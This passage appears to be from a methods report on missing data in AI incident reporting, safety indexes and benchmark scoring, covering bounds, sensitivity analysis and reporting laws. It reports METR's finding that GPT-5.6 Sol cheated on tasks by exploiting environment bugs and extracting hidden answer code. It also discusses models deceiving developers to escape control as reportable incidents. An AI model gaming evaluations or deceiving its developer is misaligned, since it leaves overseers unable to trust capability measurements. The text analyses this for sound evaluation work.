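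Merging "unknown" with "none" can make a set of incidents look much less serious than it is. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, of which 20 mention an injury, 30 say there was none and 50 enter "unknown". If the form turns "unknown" into zero, the calculated injury rate is 20%. If the analyst drops the unknowns, it is 40%. The true rate could be from 20% to 70%. The merged data also don't show which 50 cases need a follow-up call.

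Excluding incidents in which the companies or people responsible are unknown can distort a breakdown by type. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4%, or about 90. Of these, 80% involved deepfakes, which people can share online anonymously. Large technology companies were involved in 35% of all incidents. Excluding the incidents with no known developer or deployer would raise that share to about 39% and remove about 72 deepfake incidents.

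A badly defined label can mislead as much as a missing one. Since 2023, editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports on 48 incidents, but 97% of the reports did not fit that definition. Many described reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers. As a result, 29% of the incidents tagged as having a response had no known developer or deployer, three times the share of such incidents in the whole database. Readers who trusted the tag would wrongly conclude that unidentified developers are unusually willing to comment.

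Even the date and the number of incidents can be uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or thousands. When the same system fails repeatedly, the database's editors propose linking similar cases as "variants" of one incident, so that each can be counted without being presented as a new kind of failure.

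Paeth and colleagues generally advise recording uncertainty instead of waiting for complete information. Aviation and cybersecurity databases have worked this way for years, and an entry marked "cause unknown" still helps an investigator who later sees five similar ones.

### What companies must report to governments

Laws can fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report. The table combines two summaries of the main Western rules, one by Mengesha and colleagues and one from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index.

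| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | For the general-purpose models, 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
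| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred or has good reason to believe so |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

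The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work), as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A chatbot's harmful response to a suicidal user would not normally qualify. Neither would a wrong dose from hospital software, and the hospital is also not a frontier developer.

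The EU's rules cover more companies, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition of "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Companies that merely use a general-purpose model don't have to report incidents involving it unless their own system is high-risk.

Mengesha and colleagues also claim that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. That seems too strong, because the Future of Life Institute cites 2023 Chinese rules that require generative AI providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities. However, those rules mainly concern what a system publishes rather than accidents.

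More reports to governments may not improve public data. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state law requires public disclosure. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no one has a duty to combine or publish them.

Under these duties, a regulator also can't tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents, failed to notice them or broke the law. The regulator could reduce this ambiguity by requiring companies to sign a statement of the number of incidents every quarter, even if it is zero. This would not help if a company hadn't looked for incidents. The EU code of practice partly addresses that problem by asking companies to monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users a way to report incidents.

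### The delay between an incident and its report

Reporting deadlines limit only part of the delay, because they start when the company discovers an incident. Suppose a model deceives its developer on March 1 and an engineer finds the evidence in a log on May 30. Under California's rule, the company has until June 14, which is 105 days after the event. New York's 72-hour rule would require the report by June 2 but would not shorten the 90 days before discovery. A company with poor monitoring can miss an incident altogether without breaching either deadline.

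Reporting delays also make recent months look safer than earlier ones. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month, and companies report a third of them in the same month, a third in the next and a third in the month after that. At the end of June, a chart by date of occurrence would show 30 incidents for April, 20 for May and 10 for June, although nothing had improved. By September, the chart would show 30 for all three months.

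An incident report therefore needs separate fields for when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it notified the authorities. With these dates, an analyst can estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been reported and tell whether a company is slow to detect problems or slow to report them. In the New Jersey case, a single date field could have put the incident in the summer or in October, depending on which date the editor chose.

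### How a safety index treats unanswered questions

Companies can also decline to answer direct questions. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine AI companies a survey of about 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The institute has no fixed penalty for a blank answer. It gives survey responses and public evidence to seven experts, who grade companies from A to F in six areas and decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence counts. One expert can treat an unanswered question as a failure while another ignores it. The published grades are averages, so readers can't tell how much unanswered questions lowered a company's grade.

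Taking part in the survey is also one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing area. A company that doesn't respond can therefore lose marks twice, once for not taking part and again because the experts have less evidence about its whistleblowing policy or its tests.

The five companies that responded hold the top five places, with an average score of 1.83 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The other four average 0.58. Silence may not have caused the low scores, since companies with better practices have more to gain by answering. Answering also didn't guarantee a better grade, as Z.ai got a D in Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, and its overall score was only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud's.

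xAI's history is suggestive but equally inconclusive. It did not submit a survey response for the first time since the first edition of the index, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But the index also criticises gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI might have supplied some of the missing evidence in a survey response, or it might have had none.

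Even among the companies that responded, a blank can mean several things. Companies could skip any question, and choosing "Prefer not to answer" skipped the whole section on whistleblowing. Z.ai and Google DeepMind skipped that section by stating that nothing had changed since the previous year, so their blanks stand for their earlier answers. Of the other three companies, only one answered a question about deadlines for investigating whistleblowers' reports. Companies could have selected an option for having no deadlines, so a blank should not be counted as "none".

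The index's evidence on reporting to governments also combines missing information with a stated lack of policy. For xAI and Mistral, it lists "No information found". OpenAI stated in the survey that it has no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's own risk limits in safety tests. That answer covers only test results, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI has no duty to report incidents. California's law applies whatever the company's policy is.

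For the three Chinese companies, the same part of the index describes what Chinese law requires rather than what each company does. The institute added this legal background to make comparisons between countries fairer. It is useful, but a reviewer who treats it as evidence of a company's conduct fills in a missing value by assuming that the company complies.

### Whether silence should score zero

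Whether an unanswered question should score zero depends on what an index claims to measure. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, so zero is accurate when a company leaves a question unanswered. The same is true of most of the Future of Life Institute's Information Sharing grade, whose criteria reserve an F for companies that withhold or distort safety information.

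Scoring a non-answer as zero is harder to justify when the index claims to measure safety itself. Suppose two companies receive questions about ten safety practices. The first says it follows six and does not follow the other four. The second follows nine but discloses only three and declines to answer about the rest. Scoring silence as zero gives them 6 and 3, which reverses their true order. An outsider can conclude only that the second company follows between three and ten.

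The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It therefore avoids some topics, including how much companies spend on protecting their model weights.

Companies can have good reasons not to answer. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The institute also publishes all survey responses in full and tells companies not to include confidential information, so a careful legal department might leave some questions blank. These reasons are much less convincing for questions such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, since the answer wouldn't help an attacker.

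The best argument for scoring unanswered questions as zero is that, as with the regulator's questionnaire, companies will answer only the questions that make them look good if blanks aren't penalized. A zero also places the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable when outsiders can't inspect its systems and a mistake could hurt many people.

Scoring silence as zero gives a company with bad practices no reason to be honest. OpenAI's "no policy" and xAI's silence would both score zero on notifying authorities, although only OpenAI's answer gives the public something to criticise. Scoring silence below an admitted "no" would fix that, but it would also penalise companies with innocent reasons for staying silent.

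Publishing separate columns for "yes", "no" and "did not answer" lets readers decide how to count missing answers for their own purposes. A government deciding whether to buy a model could count each missing answer as a "no" until the company provides evidence. A researcher comparing companies' practices could treat missing answers as unknown. Neither can do this with the published letter grades, because the experts have already combined what companies do with what they were willing to say.

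## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and reporting

An analyst who doesn't know why values are missing can still work out how much they could change a result. The simplest way is to replace every missing value with the worst possible one, then with the best, and report both results. These two results are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why values are missing, but they require a scale with a lowest and a highest value.

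### Worst-case bounds

Let s be the share of records that have a value, and p the success rate among them. Then

lowest possible rate = s × p

highest possible rate = s × p + (1 − s)

The distance between the upper and lower bounds is 1 − s, the share of values that are missing. Collecting more records doesn't narrow it if the same share of values is missing.

Two earlier examples show how wide the range can be: the score Claude Fable 5.1 would have got on SRE Bench if no fallback had taken over after a refusal or filter, and the true satisfaction rate of the chatbot with 1,200 ratings in 100,000 chats.

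| Example | Successes | Failures | Missing | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench tasks | 28 | 39 | 195 | 10.7% | 85.1% |
| Chats | 400 | 800 | 98,800 | 0.4% | 99.2% |

An ordinary confidence interval does not include this uncertainty. If an analyst dropped the 195 tasks, Fable 5.1's score would be 42%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 54%. That interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation from scoring these 67 tasks rather than others. Adding sampling error to both ends of the worst-case range widens it to about 7% to 89%.

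Even a range this wide can settle a safety decision, because the decision may depend only on whether the true value is above or below a threshold. Suppose a developer has to add security once a model can solve 5% of some set of dangerous tasks. A range of 10.7% to 85.1% shows that the model has passed the threshold. If the threshold were 90%, the same range would show that it had not. At 50%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and the developer has to consider which mistake would be worse. If missing a danger is much worse than paying for unnecessary security, it makes sense to act on the upper end until there is better evidence.

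The range for the chatbot is useless as an estimate of satisfaction. But if the company has promised to review the chatbot whenever more than 500 chats a month leave users dissatisfied, the 800 thumbs down are enough to trigger a review, because the missing ratings could only add to that number.

Worst-case bounds are least informative when comparing models. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions, and the first gets 80 right and the second 75. If both had answered all 100 questions, the first could have scored anywhere from 15 points above the second to 5 points below it.

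### How one assumption narrows the range

The worst-case range for the chatbot includes some strange possibilities. Satisfaction can be as high as 99.2% only if every dissatisfied user left a rating, which would make them 248 times as likely to rate as satisfied users. It can be as low as 0.4% only if every satisfied user left a rating and fewer than 1% of dissatisfied users did.

An analyst can rule out such cases by making an assumption about k, the response ratio introduced earlier. Dividing the thumbs down by k corrects for dissatisfied users' greater readiness to rate:

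estimated satisfaction = 400 / (400 + 800/k)

| Response ratio k | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 16 | 89% |

Even a weak assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. If the company is confident only that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, k is at least 1, and the lowest possible satisfaction rises from 0.4% to 33%. If it is also confident that k is at most 16, the range is 33% to 89%.

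The company can also work backwards from its decision. Suppose it will offer the chatbot to more customers only if at least 75% of chats satisfy the user. Solving the formula for k gives

k = (thumbs down / thumbs up) × q / (1 − q)

where q is the required satisfaction rate. With 800 thumbs down, 400 thumbs up and a q of 75%, k is 6. This is the tipping point, and the company now has a narrower question to answer: are dissatisfied users more than six times as likely to leave a rating?

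If past surveys suggest a k between 2 and 4, satisfaction is between 50% and 67%, and the company should hold off on the launch. If they suggest 8 to 16, it can launch. If the plausible values run from 4 to 10, the decision could go either way, and the company needs better evidence about the users who did not respond. It should write down the plausible values before it calculates the tipping point, because a manager who already knows that a k of 6 is enough for a launch can usually find a reason to choose a higher value.

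### Pattern-mixture adjustment

The response ratio is an assumption about who responds. Pattern-mixture adjustment, a more general method, makes an assumption about the missing values themselves. It treats the whole set of records as a mixture of those with a value and those without:

overall rate = s × p + (1 − s) × (p + d)

Here d is the difference between the success rate in the missing cases and the rate in the observed ones. The analyst can't estimate d from the data, so they try several values. For SRE Bench, p is 41.8% and s is 67/262.

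| Assumption about the 195 missing tasks | d, in points | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 would have failed them all | −41.8 | 10.7% |
| It would have done 20 points worse than on the others | −20 | 26.9% |
| It would have done equally well | 0 | 41.8% |
| It would have done 20 points better | +20 | 56.7% |
| It would have solved them all | +58.2 | 85.1% |

Dropping the missing tasks may look like the neutral choice, but it assumes that d is exactly zero.

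To reach 50% overall, Fable 5.1 would have had to solve 103 of the 195 missing tasks, or 53%, so the tipping point is a d of about 11 points. Only 16% of these tasks ended in success even with help from a fallback, which is some evidence against so high a value. But the fallback models may be weaker than Fable 5.1, and switching models partway through a task may have hurt performance.

The chatbot's response ratio, k, can be converted to d. If k is 8, then 80.6% of the unrated chats satisfied the user, so d is about 47 points. People will probably find k easier to judge when the question is why users respond, and d easier when a filter caused the gap.

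Different causes of non-response can have different values of d. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, a filter blocks 20, and 10 time out because of a server fault. The worst-case range is 60% to 90%. The fault had nothing to do with the questions, so the analyst can assume that the model would have got 86% of those 10 right, the same rate as on the questions it answered. If experts think it would have got between 40% and 90% of the blocked questions right, the range narrows to 77% to 87%. The analyst can calculate this narrower range only if the record distinguishes blocks from timeouts.

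### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test run can produce an answer and still leave the value of interest missing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

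A successful cheat doesn't reveal whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 71 hours lies well outside the interval around 11.3. Each interval measures only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a treatment, so it can't show whether the choice was right.

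METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of 270 hours, far beyond what the test can measure reliably. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so this estimate is an extrapolation from very few tasks.

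The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for comparison with METR's other results because it follows the same rule. As a measure of capability, it could be too low, just like a score that counts refusals as failures, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. It could also be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it failed to detect as success.

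METR still reached a conclusion about risk using other evidence. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This is sensible when the main measurement fails, though part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. A better measurement would require new runs. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions and fewer loopholes might recover some of the missing results.

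### Following up a random sample

Bounds and tipping points show what an analyst would need to know, and a follow-up study can supply some of it. The company picks a random sample of unrated chats and makes a serious effort to get an answer from each user. The sample has to be random because users who are easy to reach may differ from the rest in the same way as users who rate without being asked.

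Suppose the company contacts 500 such users, all of them answer, and 403 were satisfied. The estimate for all 100,000 chats is

(400 + 98,800 × 403/500) / 100,000 = 80%

with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The company no longer has to assume a value for k. It can calculate that k was about 8 and use that figure until it changes the chatbot.

In practice, some of the 500 will not answer. If only 300 answer and 240 of them were satisfied, the satisfaction rate among the 500 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, and the rate for all chats from about 48% to 87%. That range is much narrower than 0.4% to 99.2%, but it wouldn't settle a decision with a threshold of 75%.

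Following up with people who don't answer therefore reduces uncertainty more than contacting a large sample. If the company contacts 120 users and gets answers from 108, the missing answers leave a range of about 10 points instead of 40. The standard error is larger, at nearly 4 points, but the total uncertainty is smaller. Each answer costs more, since the company may need to send several reminders or offer a payment, and some users will resent the contact. The company also has to ask soon, before users forget the chat.

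An evaluator can do the same with refused questions if the developer provides a version of the model without filters. For SRE Bench, the evaluator might rerun a random 40 of the 195 refused tasks. If Fable 5.1 solved 18 of them, its estimated score on the whole benchmark would be 44%, with a standard error of about 5 points. This would take about a fifth of the computing needed to rerun all 195. Getting access is harder, and removing the filters must not change the model in other ways. If the model itself refuses some of the 40, those tasks need their own bounds.

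### What current guidance asks for

Evaluators who followed published guidance would give readers much of the information they need to check how refusals were treated, but the guidance leaves important choices open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices released in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

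According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, calls for qualified claims, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Outsiders could use the transcripts to find refusals and recalculate a score under a different rule for handling them.

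The draft's advice on uncertainty would help less with refusals. According to Princeton University, it names the randomness in a model's answers and the selection of test questions as two sources of variation that add together. A standard error that included both would still not account for the 195 missing results on SRE Bench.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about refusals in its July 2026 guidance. It advises evaluators to sort failures into categories, keep full logs of both the model under test and any model that grades it, and check automatic scanners that use language models against human labels. It also advises them to use the same scoring criteria for every model, which rules out dropping one model's refusals while counting another's as errors. But the guidance has no rule on whether refused questions belong in the denominator,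 and it excludes interpreting results from its scope.

If the evaluator doesn't choose a rule, the software's defaults apply. Inspect normally scores a refusal as zero but leaves out a question if the grader fails. These defaults are reasonable for some purposes, but a reader can't tell from a published average that they were used.

A rule for handling refusals that suits a capability test may be wrong for a safety test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. On that definition, a refusal is a result rather than missing data.

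### A minimum report

The methods in this section require four pieces of information, which together make a reasonable minimum for any published result:

- the number of non-responses, by cause
- the rule for treating each cause, and the date when the evaluator fixed it
- the result under at least two treatments
- refusal rates by group or topic

In a hypothetical 200-question test, the evaluator decided beforehand to count all non-responses as failures in the main result.

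| | Biology | Other topics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Right | 15 | 120 | 135 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Refusals | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Classifier blocks | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical failures | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Refusals and blocks, share of questions** | 58% | 3% | 17% |
| **Accuracy, non-responses as failures** | 30% | 80% | 67.5% |
| **Accuracy, non-responses dropped** | 75% | 86% | 84% |
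| **Highest possible accuracy** | 90% | 87% | 87.5% |

The model's 84% average on answered questions mostly describes topics other than biology, as the table shows. With no refusals or other gaps, its accuracy in biology could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so nobody can tell from this test whether it knows more or less about biology than about the other topics.

A sensitivity analysis should compare two treatments of refusals that make different assumptions about whatever is in doubt. Dropping refusals and filling them in with the average of the answered questions would give the same accuracy, so reporting both would add nothing. Worst-case bounds are a good default for percentages because they cover every possibility, including inconvenient ones. For measures with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon, an evaluator can report the result under each plausible treatment.

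The choice of groups matters too. *GYROval* reports unusable responses by test condition, and the rates are close, at 1.79% in English, 2.07% in Russian and 2.53% at a second setting for the randomness of the output. A breakdown by model is more informative, because four of the 20 models accounted for every case in which a model never gave a usable answer to an English scenario.

Fixing the rule in advance matters most when the treatments give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who chooses afterwards can pick the result that suits the sponsor, or the one that looks most plausible. The International Network calls preregistration best practice, which means agreeing on methods, and even a draft of the report, before starting work on the model.

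No plan will anticipate every cause of non-response. For example, a provider may add a filter halfway through a test. The evaluator can then publish the result under the plan's original rule, add a second result under the revised rule, and state when and why the rule changed.
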